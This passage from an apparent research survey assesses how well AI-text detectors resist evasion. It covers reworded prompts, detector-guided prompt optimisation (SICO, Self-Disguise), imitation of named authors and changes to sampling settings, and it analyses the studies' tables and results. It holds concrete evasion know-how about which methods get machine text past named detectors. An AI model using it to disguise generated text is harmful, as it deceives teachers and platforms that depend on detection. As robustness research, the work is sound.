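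The attacker often doesn't know which detector a school or website uses. Shannon considered a similar objection in cryptography and answered it by treating the choice of system as part of the key. A student who thinks the school uses one of four popular detectors can look for a text that passes all four. The student may not need any technical skill, since someone who trains a rewriter against a popular detector can share it. But Shannon's expectation that a system will be found out "in the long run" fits a product that thousands of schools use for years much better than a private classifier that a website replaces every few months.

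Carlini and colleagues also give some support to studying limited attackers. They write that a test's purpose should determine its method, and that testing a spam filter whose model attackers cannot reach differs greatly from testing a self-driving car's vision system. They add that an attack from outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't refute its claims, so a gradient attack on SimpleAI doesn't refute the results of Wang and colleagues about limited attackers. Still, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and consider tests without adaptation "of very limited utility". These positions are compatible, because a spammer who cannot download the filter still knows it exists and can learn from which messages get through.

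Attacks may also fail to transfer from a substitute to the real detector. In Carlini and Wagner's hardest case, a detector that used randomness, 90% of the altered digits that fooled one copy also fooled another copy trained on different data. Allowing 15% more distortion raised this to 98%. But those copies had the same design, and an attacker who guesses the wrong kind of detector may do much worse. In RAID, swapping in synonyms lowered Binoculars' accuracy and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. The objection is therefore stronger against an attacker who has to guess than against one who can query the detector and train a substitute on its answers.

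Defenders can adapt as well. Zhou and colleagues ran ten rounds in which they attacked a detector, retrained it with most of the attacked texts added to its training data, and attacked the new version. The detector caught 0.4% of the attacked texts in the first round and 85% in the tenth, while the time per attack rose from 9 seconds to 32. This probably overstates the improvement, because the method of attack was the same in every round. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack it is trained on and remain weak against others.

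Finally, a worst case can give a poor picture of ordinary risk. If a fraction q of machine texts comes from adaptive attackers, the overall detection rate is

(1 − q) · r_ordinary + q · r_adaptive

If a detector catches 80% of ordinary machine texts and 5% of those from adaptive attackers, its overall detection rate depends on q, the share of machine texts that come from adaptive attackers. It catches 78.5% overall when q is 2%, and 42.5% when q is 50%. A benchmark can't be used to measure q, which depends on who submits texts and what they stand to gain. Carlini and colleagues accept that where attacks are very rare and errors do little harm, robustness may not be worth any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

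*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors on two collections of text and found that the choice of generator and the length of the text affected the detectors more than any attack it tried. False accusations were concentrated among short texts. Most robustness tests alter only the machine texts, but honest writers also correct their grammar and paraphrase. When the study applied the same changes to human texts, some detectors misclassified up to 100% of them.

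The right test depends on the decision it will inform. A teacher who wants to know how many generated essays a detector will miss needs a test with a realistic mix of students. A company deciding whether to publish its watermark detector needs to test the worst case, so Milis and colleagues treat the harm done by an attacker who sees token-level scores as the upper limit on the harm from publishing.

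## How much prompts alone reduce detection

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort. Wang and colleagues found that its effect on detection depends heavily on the detector. They report each detector's AUROC under attack as a percentage of its AUROC on ordinary text from the same generator. A value of 100 means the attack did not change the AUROC, and a value above 100 means it made the machine text easier to detect. The table covers six detectors and the three prompting attacks.

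| Detector | Reworded prompt, GPT-J | Reworded prompt, GPT-4 | Example texts, GPT-4 | Letter substitution, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 105.3 | 111.3 | 96.8 | 16.4 |
| LogRank | 105.0 | 111.7 | 97.4 | 16.6 |
| DetectGPT (10 copies, normalised) | 99.9 | 112.9 | 97.2 | 35.6 |
| OpenAI detector, large | 110.4 | 128.1 | 99.8 | 57.3 |
| SimpleAI | 25.6 | 33.2 | 102.6 | 107.4 |
| DeBERTa | 43.7 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 108.1 |

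### Rewording the prompt

Rewording the news opening used as the prompt cut SimpleAI's AUROC from 0.880 to about 0.23 on GPT-J's text and from 0.868 to about 0.29 on GPT-4's, so it usually rated human articles as more machine-like than generated ones. Most other detectors did as well as before or better. For example, the AUROC of OpenAI's large detector rose from 0.577 to about 0.74 on GPT-4's text.

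Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how developers train these classifiers. Most trained detectors learn from texts generated with a fixed set of well-made prompts, so they learn the style those prompts produce as well as the features of the generator itself. A new kind of prompt changes the style, and the classifier loses part of what it relied on. DeBERTa's results on GPT-J, where it had trained on continuations of the original openings, fit this account. Its performance hardly changed on GPT-4, perhaps because GPT-4's chat training gives its text a recognisable style whatever the prompt, while GPT-J had no such training and its style follows the prompt more closely.

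Part of SimpleAI's drop may simply come from a changed opening. In the sample texts that Wang and colleagues print, the generated article begins with the words of the prompt, so rewording the prompt also replaces the opening that the human and machine versions otherwise share, which is about a sixth of a typical text.

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, tested the dependence on prompt style more directly. They had seven language models write abstracts, news, reviews and answers under six kinds of prompt. The first three were a bare request, a request with three human texts as examples, and a request to match the style of a single human text. Two others asked the model to work step by step, and the last had it criticise its own draft and revise it to sound more human. They then trained a separate classifier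 for every combination of prompt, model and type of text, 168 for each of two base models, and tested each on text produced with the other prompts.

The classifiers were nearly perfect when the training and test texts came from the same kind of prompt. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when only the training texts or only the test texts came from the three-example prompts. Other changes of prompt had small effects, even having the model revise its text to sound human. Changing the subject matter reduced accuracy more, with classifiers trained on abstracts scoring as low as 57% on news, where guessing would score 50%.

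Xia and colleagues also compared 80 measures of language with the changes in accuracy to look for features that explained these drops. Across all models and subjects, no feature explained much of the effect of prompts, but some were strongly linked to it within a single model and subject. For Llama's product reviews, for example, the correlation between lost accuracy and the number of short sentences exceeded 0.7. Because the features that matter differ from one training set to the next, an attacker would find it hard to predict which change of style will work.

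### Showing the generator human writing

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a human text to imitate and a machine text to avoid, and no detector in their study lost more than 5% of its AUROC. GPT-4's articles came to resemble human articles more closely as measured by MAUVE, which rose from 0.483 to 0.680, but they remained about as easy to detect.

Wang and colleagues tried only one prompt format, with one example of each kind. Xia and colleagues' three-example prompts had a clearer effect, but the detector still classified 80% of texts correctly.

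### Writing with swapped letters

Letter substitution, which the attacker reverses after GPT-4 finishes writing, showed the opposite pattern. GLTR's AUROC fell to 16% of its original value and DetectGPT's to 36%, while SimpleAI's and DeBERTa's did not fall.

Probability-based detectors fail here because they score a text that the generator never saw. If y is the garbled text and x the cleaned one, the two systems compute different quantities:

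generator: p(y_t | prompt, y_1 … y_(t−1))

detector: p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

Suppose a prompt makes the generator write "weather" as "wezther", and the attacker corrects the spelling afterward. The generator chooses each word based on the garbled text before it, but the detector computes that word's probability given the corrected text. That probability is often lower, which the detector treats as a sign of human writing. The capybara problem is a milder version of this mismatch, since there the detector lacks only the prompt. Trained detectors don't compute these probabilities, and the phrases and sentence structures they rely on survive the correction.

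The attack also produced bad text. Perplexity rose from 2.04 to 4.97 on the researchers' scale, and MAUVE fell from 0.483 to 0.056. Some of the drop in detection therefore reflects worse writing, since a detector that treats surprising words as a sign of human writing will also accept clumsy ones. Wang and colleagues see no direct way to fix the weakness and suggest screening texts for strange expressions instead.

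The study reports that DeBERTa's AUROC on GPT-4 text rose to 108% of its original value after the attack, which is impossible because the original value was 1.000. The researchers may have divided this column by the GPT-J results, since an AUROC of 0.994 would be 108% of DeBERTa's 0.919 on GPT-J. OpenAI's large detector scored only 0.58 before the attack. If the column does use the GPT-J baseline, the detector fell to about 0.51, a much smaller drop than the reported 57% of its original AUROC suggests. GLTR fails with either baseline, scoring 0.10 or 0.14.

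### Prompts built with a detector's help

Two better-known prompting attacks had larger reported effects, but both use a detector to build the prompt. *Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a method called SICO to build prompts for GPT-3.5, which then wrote essays, answers and fake reviews. SICO needs 40 human-written examples and costs about a dollar per prompt. It lowered AUROC by about 0.5 on average across six detectors. On essays, GPTZero's AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.184, and that of OpenAI's own classifier fell from 0.789 to 0.311. Human raters gave the SICO essays 3.84 out of 5 for readability, against 3.92 for human essays.

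SICO starts by asking the model to describe how human answers differ from its own. The model then rewrites some of its answers to fit that description, and these become the examples in the prompt. An algorithm goes on to replace words and sentences in the examples, keeping the replacements that most lower a detector's estimate that a machine wrote them. It accepts a new prompt p only if p scores higher than the old one on a set of 32 tasks:

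U(p) = 1 − average of P_AI(text written under p)

P_AI is the detector's probability that the text is machine-written, and the detector in the main experiments was SimpleAI. SICO uses a detector to build its prompt, so it falls outside the limited threat model. It is still closer to that model than most adaptive attacks, because the attacker uses one public detector as a stand-in and never queries the other five. Once the prompt is built, anyone can reuse it without a detector.

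Lu and colleagues also removed parts of SICO one at a time, which shows how much of its effect could be achieved without a detector. They tested a version in which GPT-3.5 rewrites its own finished essays, and averaged the AUROC over SimpleAI, OpenAI's classifier and DetectGPT.

| Prompt given to GPT-3.5 | Detector consulted? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (original essays) | No | 0.844 |
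| Unedited human texts as examples | No | 0.863 |
| Plain request to paraphrase | No | 0.713 |
| SICO before any optimisation | No | 0.585 |
| Full SICO | Yes | 0.292 |

About 0.26 of the total 0.55 reduction came before the detector was involved, so an attacker without access to the detector could have achieved it. That reduction left detection at 0.585, not far above chance. Raw human examples made detection slightly easier, which agrees with the small effect that Wang and colleagues saw on GPT-4. Lu and colleagues suspect that human texts vary too much for the model to pick up a common style from a few examples.

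They also found that rewriting an essay fooled probability-based detectors more than writing one from scratch. On essays, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.149 for rewritten text and 0.441 for text that GPT-3.5 wrote directly under a SICO prompt. They again attribute this to the missing prompt. When a model rewrites a text, its word choices depend heavily on the original, which the detector doesn't have.

*Self-Disguise Attack* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2025) relies on a detector even more. A language model writes texts, and a model is then asked to describe what the ones that the SimpleAI detector labels human have in common. The method adds this description to the prompt and repeats the process until SimpleAI flags few new texts. The final prompt also includes texts that passed as examples. The description and the examples both depend on SimpleAI's labels, so the limited attacker cannot use any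 part of the attack. The table gives the average share of 200 machine texts that four trained detectors caught.

| Generator | No attack | SICO | Self-Disguise Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 60.6% | 71.3% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.5% | 64.1% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.0% | 54.5% | 26.8% |

In this test, SICO got nearly everything from Llama and DeepSeek past SimpleAI, the detector it had trained against, but the other detectors flagged SICO text more often than ordinary text. RADAR, a detector trained against an adversary, flagged 36.5% of Qwen-max's plain texts and all of its SICO texts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues were running a competitor's method and may not have tuned it as carefully as their own. Still, the result suggests that SICO's success in 2023 depended partly on the detectors available then.

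The Self-Disguise Attack lowered the average detection rate for every generator, by between 15 and 22 percentage points, though it made Llama's text easier for RADAR to catch. Detection was also weak before the attack. SimpleAI, a detector then two years old, caught only 10.5% of DeepSeek-V3's unaltered texts. The researchers tested only machine texts at a fixed threshold, so their figures don't measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing.

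### Instructions against current commercial detectors

Even in 2023, simple instructions did not get text past commercial detectors. In *Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detectors*, Fishchuk and Braun (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for essays with less predictable wording and more varied sentences, advice that was then popular among users. They ran ten essays per prompt through OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, OpenAI's later classifier and Turnitin, which score text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Scores dropped on all three, but only the GPT-2 detector's fell below 0.5. Asking for the essay again, or giving longer instructions in the first request, had no effect.

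Detectors have improved since. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares seven of them on human writing and on unattacked output from eight model families. At a fixed threshold, Pangram classified 98.2% of texts correctly, GPTZero 90.9% and Originality.ai 89.7%.

In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) tested whether a style instruction could help Claude Opus 5 evade version 4 of Pangram. They gave the model 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks and told it to write like a person and avoid the usual signs of AI prose. Pangram's score is the fraction of a document that it classifies as AI-written.

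| Task | Pangram score, no instruction | Pangram score, with instruction | Quality, no instruction | Quality, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Answers from a supplied document | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.823 | 0.672 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Health questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.703 | 0.638 |

Asking Claude to sound human did not reduce detection on any task, and it lowered the quality of the answers on two. Answers based on a document had low detection scores mainly because Claude copied much of their wording from the document. When asked to sound human, it apparently copied less, and Pangram flagged more of the answer.

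A finding in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) may explain why such instructions fail. Xu and colleagues tested GPTZero and Pangram on text from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The detectors often classified this text as overwhelmingly human, but did not do so for text from the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors track traces of instruction tuning more than anything common to all machine text. A chat model asked to write like a person is still instruction-tuned, so those traces are likely to remain.

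### Imitating a named writer

A test on another commercial detector gave a very different result. Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, gave Gemini 991 AI-written answers to everyday questions, each with a sample from one of 55 published authors, and asked for a rewrite in that author's style. The median score from QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0%, and the mean from 67.9% to 11.2%. The researchers used Gemini, a closed model, through its ordinary chat window, so this attack is well within the limited threat model.

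The effect varied with the author being imitated. For ten authors, every rewrite scored 0%, while for six the mean score stayed above 50%. Most of those six write explanatory prose about science, policy or ideas. Ameen and colleagues suggest that QuillBot may classify measured, expository writing as machine-made whoever wrote it. They could have tested this by running excerpts from the imitated authors' own work through the detector, but they didn't. If they are right, the detector would also falsely flag people who write such prose.

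Copying explains some of the drop. Where more than a fifth of a rewrite's five-word sequences were copied from the author's sample, the mean score was 1.5%. But two-thirds of the rewrites reused less than 5%, and these still averaged only 15.2%. The study has more serious weaknesses. The rewrites were about four times as long as the originals, and nobody checked whether they kept the meaning. The study also had no comparison with a plain request to rewrite, so the author's sample may have contributed little. QuillBot had scored 269 of the originals below 20% before Gemini rewrote them, so it was already missing over a quarter of the unedited machine text.

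The studies by Ameen and colleagues and by Dhingra and Pruthi used different models, detectors and kinds of prompt, and any of these could explain the gap between their results. Running Gemini's rewrites through Pangram would show whether the detector explains it. For now, Ameen and colleagues' result is good evidence that prompting can evade QuillBot's detector, but weak evidence about detectors in general.

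### When the detector has seen the trick

A detector's developers can also collect the output of known prompts and retrain the detector on it. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as part of an annual contest in which some teams build detectors and others try to fool them. The winning recipe of 2025 used translation into Hindi and back, with an instruction to leave imperfections. It got between 96% and 99% of the three models' texts past a classifier trained on the contest's data. A classifier retrained on the output of such recipes missed no more than 2.5%, and it detected text made with the 2025 recipe more easily than undisguised text.

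The researchers then looked for prompts that would still work after a detector was retrained, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 20 topics. The table shows the share of texts that passed as human. The first group of detectors was trained only on the contest's data. The retrained detector was also trained on the researchers' disguised texts and on about 1,000 passages from old books, which they added as further examples of human writing.

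| Style requested | Passed detectors trained on contest data | Passed retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| "Caveman" English | 93% | 0% |
| Stream of consciousness | 69% | 9% |
| Early twentieth-century prose | 5% | 66% |
| The same, imitating a period sample Claude wrote | 19% | 85% |
| Stream of consciousness with a named narrator | 98% | 65% |

Most styles that beat one kind of detector failed against the other. An attacker who doesn't know how a detector was trained therefore can't tell whether to ask for caveman English or period prose, and if they choose wrong, the detector catches nearly every text.

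When Claude imitated human texts from the contest's training data, none of the imitations got past the retrained detector. Galat and Rizoiu conclude that detectors fail on writing unlike anything in their training data, but not on close imitations of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors in the first group had seen the same human texts and still caught most of the period prose. The machine texts a detector learns from probably matter as much as the human ones. Adding the old books was meant to close the gap but slightly widened it, from 80% to 85% for the strongest period style. The researchers think this taught the detector to accept period prose as human without teaching it to tell real period prose from imitations.

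The retrained detector wrongly flagged no more than about 4% of the contest's human texts, so it wasn't simply lenient or harsh. But these are research classifiers, and Galat and Rizoiu didn't run the new styles through Pangram or GPTZero. They also tried 13 strategies and could see which ones worked. Their winning contest entry used the scores of eight detectors to choose among candidate texts, which an attacker with only prompt and sampling access to the generator couldn't do.

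Stream of consciousness with a narrator was the only style to do well against both kinds of detector. Three language models that acted as judges of the period style found it about as natural as Claude's ordinary text, while the 2025 recipe had read much less naturally. The narrator style failed completely on only one topic, an essay on music criticism, where the retrained detector caught all 14 texts. The researchers attribute this to the argument showing through the narrative. The style is also a poor fit for a student's argumentative essay, since a teacher would notice a modernist monologue without a detector.

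## How much sampling settings reduce detection

An attacker can change how the generator samples each token without changing the prompt. Probability-based detectors are especially vulnerable to this because they rely on generators mostly picking likely tokens. In one test, slightly raising a single setting made a nearly perfect detector rate almost every machine text as more human than the human texts. But the largest effects came from open models, and often from text that reads badly. Some providers also no longer let customers change these settings on their newest models.

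### What each setting does

Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_T(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σ_i p(i)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is the same as dividing every logit by T before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At 1.5, the probabilities become about 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16.

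For top-p, S is the smallest set of tokens that together reach probability p:

p_top(k) = p(k) / Σ_(i in S) p(i) if k is in S, and 0 otherwise

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With top-p at 0.8, the generator keeps the first two, because the first alone falls short of 0.8 and the two together reach 0.90. It drops the third token, which raises the probabilities of the other two to 0.78 and 0.22. Top-k instead keeps a fixed number of tokens.

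A repetition penalty θ divides the logit of every token that has already appeared:

l′_k = l_k / θ if k has appeared, and l_k otherwise

A repetition penalty divides the logit of any token that has already appeared by a constant θ. Logits of 5.00, 3.75 and 3.05 give probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If only the first token has appeared and θ is 1.2, its logit drops to 4.17 and the probabilities become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The effect depends on the size of the logits. Adding 10 to all three would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but the same penalty would then cut the first token's probability from 0.70 to 0.16. Dividing a negative logit by θ would make a repeated token more likely, so standard software multiplies negative logits by θ instead.

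Dubois and colleagues write the penalty as an exponent of 1/θ on the token's probability. As written, this would favour repeated tokens when θ is above 1, because an exponent below 1 raises a probability. But they generated their texts with a standard software library, and the penalised texts were much more varied, so the penalty evidently discouraged repetition as usual.

OpenAI offers two penalties that subtract from the logit. If a token has appeared c times, the formula is

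l′_k = l_k − presence penalty (if c > 0) − c × frequency penalty

A presence penalty of 0.6 lowers the first token's probability in the example from 0.70 to 0.56, however often the token has appeared. A frequency penalty of 0.6 has the same effect after one appearance, but after five it lowers the probability to 0.10. In a long essay, a frequency penalty therefore penalizes common words such as "the" most.

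All these settings apply one fixed rule at every step, whereas decoding access allows a different change each time.

### What this does to a predictability score

A probability-based detector doesn't know which settings the attacker used. It scores each token with the model's original probabilities p, although the generator drew the token from an altered distribution p′. The average surprise per token is

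S = −Σ_k p′(k) log p(k)

For the three-token example, using natural logarithms, this gives:

| Setting | Probabilities used for the draw | Average surprise | Divided by the surprise at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.59, 0.25, 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
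| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 1.09 | 1.36 |

The last column is a simplified Binoculars score that uses one model instead of two. Low temperatures and top-p reduce the score, which makes the text easier to identify as machine-written. A high temperature or a repetition penalty raises the score and makes the text more surprising than the model's ordinary output.

The example understates the effect because it has only three tokens, while a real vocabulary has tens of thousands, most with tiny probabilities. Before rescaling, a temperature of 1.1 multiplies the weight of a token with probability 0.7 by 1.03, and the weight of a one-in-a-million token by 3.5. Each unlikely token remains unlikely, but there are so many that the generator picks one of them noticeably more often. An odd token also becomes part of the context for later tokens, so the text can drift further from normal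 writing.

### Thirty-seven settings on one model

Dubois and colleagues took 2,000 human-written English texts from RAID and had Llama-3.2-3B write 37 counterparts to each. One used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, and the other 36 used different settings, with one setting changed at a time. They then ran two probability-based detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on the results.

The study favored the detectors by using Llama-3.2-3B itself and its instruction-tuned version as the scoring models. An outside detector would rarely have such a close match to the generator. The table shows some of the results. The human texts had a mean perplexity of 14.3.

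| Setting | Mean perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Top-k 100 | 11.1 | 0.919 | 0.842 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
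| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 547 | 0.016 | 0.477 |

Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.99 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.02 at 1.1. Its scores still separated AI text from human text at 1.1, because reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.98.

Adding a second threshold can catch machine texts that score on either side of the human range. Suppose human texts score between 0.9 and 1.1, machine texts written at a low temperature score below 0.9, and those written at a high temperature score above 1.1. The usual rule flags only the low scores, but a rule that flags everything outside the human range catches both groups. Dubois and colleagues point out that this would make Binoculars effective again under a repetition penalty of 1.05. It would not help Fast-DetectGPT, because its scores for human and machine texts overlap almost completely at that setting.

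The second threshold, which treats very surprising text as machine-written, may misclassify some human writing, such as poetry, but the study didn't measure this. It also doesn't help in the middle of the range. Binoculars' AUROC was 0.945 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.020 at 1.1, so it probably passes through 0.5 somewhere in between, where human and machine scores may overlap too much for either threshold to separate them. An attacker without access to the detector can't locate that point, but could aim for text about as varied as human writing.

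Dubois and colleagues identified five settings that came closest to human writing on their measures of vocabulary. Three of these, top-k at 100 and two less common settings that also discard unlikely tokens, left Binoculars with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.92. This is a much smaller drop than at a temperature of 1.1, but it may be more relevant to a real attacker, who needs readable text. High temperatures and strong penalties often produce grammatical errors and even changes of language. Even the mildest penalty, 1.05, pushed one measure of varied vocabulary to over four times the human level. Dubois and colleagues didn't ask readers to rate the texts, so it is unclear at what point a teacher would notice.

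The mean perplexity of 612 may also be misleading, because a few very strange texts can dominate such an average. For example, one setting gave a mean of 307, while the settings on either side of it gave 6.5 and 19.7.

The researchers then correlated each detector's AUROC with other measurements across the settings to find what predicts its failure. The size of the change to the probabilities barely predicted AUROC, with a correlation of −0.06 for Binoculars on one measure. For example, a very low top-p changes the distribution a lot but makes text easier to detect. The best predictor was the scoring model's average uncertainty about the next token, with a correlation of −0.91. When that uncertainty is high, the two scoring models' predictions also differ more, which the detectors treat as a sign of human writing.

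Perplexity predicts fairly well which sampling settings will reduce detection. When Dubois and colleagues compared only rankings, perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 and uncertainty had one of −0.98. Perplexity's ordinary correlation was −0.46, and they conclude that it isn't the best predictor. That figure probably understates the relationship, because perplexity ranged from 2.6 to over 14,000 and a few extreme values distort an ordinary correlation.

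They also tried to repair the detectors by replacing the main scoring model's probabilities with an average over all 37 settings. This improved results slightly in most cases but helped little at the settings where the detectors had failed. At a temperature of 1.1, Binoculars' AUROC rose only from 0.020 to 0.034.

### Training on mixed settings

The same remedy worked better for trained detectors. Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on text from one sampling setting or a mixture of settings, then tested them on text from other settings. The table shows the average accuracy for each group of settings. Random guessing would score about 50%.

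| Trained on | Tested on temperature below 1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 68% | 94% |
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 87% |
| Temperature above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 88% | 52% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 70% | 98% | 96% | 57% |
| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

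A classifier trained only on low-temperature text missed much of the high-temperature text, and one trained only on high-temperature text missed even more of the low-temperature text. Training on text generated at a temperature of 1 worked best across other settings, perhaps because such text contains both common and rare words. Training on a mixture of settings gave at least 95% accuracy on every setting, so detector developers who can generate text from a model at many settings can avoid most of this loss in accuracy.

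Training on a mix of sampling settings had no drawback in these tests because the human texts came from the same sources in training and testing. When the researchers replaced the human test texts, which were BBC News articles, with news from another collection, average accuracy fell to 72%. If this test was half human and half machine text, and the classifier still caught about 95% of the machine texts, it must have wrongly flagged around half of the new human articles. Mixed training made the classifier robust to the attacker's settings but left it unreliable on unfamiliar human writing.

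### Repetition penalties in RAID

Dugan and colleagues tested more generators and detectors than Dubois and colleagues but fewer settings. They report that a repetition penalty of 1.2 lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points, with greedy decoding as well as sampling. This figure comes from averages over classes of detector, and detection fell far more for some individual detectors.

The table shows the share of machine-generated texts detected at a 5% false positive rate. The open base models are GPT-2, Mistral and MPT, the open chat models are LLaMA 2, Mistral and MPT, and the closed chat models are ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Cohere's. The closed models have dashes where results for text generated with a repetition penalty would go, because RAID has no such text for them.

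| Detector | Generators | Greedy | Greedy with penalty | Sampling | Sampling with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Open base | 99.9% | 62.3% | 72.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | Open chat | 99.9% | 86.6% | 99.7% | 60.6% |
| Binoculars | Closed chat | 99.2% | – | 92.1% | – |
| GPTZero | Open base | 74.7% | 34.6% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| GPTZero | Open chat | 98.8% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 82.5% |
| GPTZero | Closed chat | 92.3% | – | 88.5% | – |
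| Originality.ai | Open base | 99.9% | 64.1% | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Originality.ai | Open chat | 98.6% | 86.3% | 97.7% | 72.5% |
| Originality.ai | Closed chat | 96.8% | – | 89.0% | – |

In RAID, Binoculars caught 0.6% of the text that base models generated by sampling with a repetition penalty. Flagging texts at random at the same false positive rate would have caught 5%, so Binoculars probably scored this text as more human than human writing, as happened with detectors in the tests by Dubois and colleagues. RAID uses a single threshold for each detector, so its results don't show whether a second threshold would have caught these texts.

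Chat models were much less affected. Sampling alone lowered Binoculars' detection rate by 27.5 points on base models and 0.2 points on open chat models. Chat training probably concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so even unrestricted sampling rarely picks a strange one. Dubois and colleagues used a base model, so their results may overstate how much the same settings would reduce detection of chatbot text. Combined with sampling, the penalty still reduced detection on chat models, from 98.4% to 82.5% for GPTZero and from 99.7% to 60.6% for Binoculars.

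The only comparison for the closed chat models is between greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 1. The three detectors in the table caught 4 to 8 points less of the sampled text. OpenAI's API uses a temperature of 1 by default, so its customers get this reduction in detection without changing any settings.

Dugan and colleagues say penalised text often sounds more human, while Dubois and colleagues call it unnatural. These descriptions seem to conflict, but the teams used different models, and a penalty that ruins the output of a 3-billion-parameter base model may only make a larger chat model less repetitive. Neither team measured this with readers.

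### Penalties on GPT-3.5

Fishchuk and Braun tested the penalties available to OpenAI's customers. They had GPT-3.5 write 500-word argumentative essays and changed the temperature, top-p, frequency penalty and presence penalty in steps of 0.1. They scored the essays with the three detectors from their prompt tests.

Lowering the temperature or top-p made the essays easier to detect. The researchers didn't test temperatures above 1, because the essays got worse and varied widely in length. Raising either penalty lowered the scores on all three detectors.

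A moderate frequency penalty lowered the average detector score below 0.5, the midpoint between human and machine, at little more than half the level where the essays became hard to read. The presence penalty had to be about three times as large to do the same, well past the level where the essays began to lose focus. This is probably because a frequency penalty, unlike a presence penalty, grows with every repetition. Combining the two lowered detection at smaller values of each.

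Fishchuk and Braun conclude that both penalties work as attacks without harming quality. Their results support this better for the frequency penalty, since the presence penalty lowered scores at acceptable quality but didn't bring them below 0.5. The starting scores were also not very high, averaging between 0.67 and 0.77 on the three detectors in a sample of ten unaltered essays. The researchers judged quality themselves and report average scores, not the share of essays flagged at a known false positive rate. OpenAI has since withdrawn its classifier, so the results are mostly evidence about the detectors of 2023.

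### Tests on newer models

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, varied the temperature, top-p and frequency penalty of GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote abstracts of about 200 words, each beginning with the first 30 tokens of a real one. The detectors scored the abstracts with GPT-J, a much older open model, because an outsider would have to use a substitute for GPT-5.

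Several existing probability-based detectors did worse as the frequency penalty rose. The researchers' own detectors, Uncertainty and Uncertainty++, were more stable. They use only the tokens to which the scoring model assigned the lowest probabilities, since both humans and machines use common phrases. On ordinary GPT-5 abstracts, their AUROCs were 4.4 and 3.1 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those of the strongest comparable methods. Across the varied settings, their average advantage over the same methods grew to 7.5 and 11.6 points.

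Guo and colleagues attribute the stability partly to Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

H_α(p) = (1 / (1 − α)) · log Σ_v p(v)^α

If a change of settings makes the generator choose a token that is γ times less likely, the token's log-probability falls by log γ, which can grow without limit. The entropy summarises the whole distribution, so changing the probability of one unlikely token provably moves it by only a small, bounded amount. But in the paper's tests, removing the entropy lowered AUROC by only 0.9 points on average, while using all the tokens instead of the least likely ones lowered it by 6.7. The choice of tokens may therefore explain more of the stability, though that comparison used ordinary text, so it doesn't settle the question.

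It is also unclear which settings GPT-5 accepted in this study, because Guo and colleagues list the generator only as "GPT-5". GPT-5 rejects temperature changes from ordinary customers, and in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a customer asks about a frequency penalty that doesn't work either. The researchers may have used a version that allowed these changes, so we can't tell whether an ordinary customer could repeat the attack.

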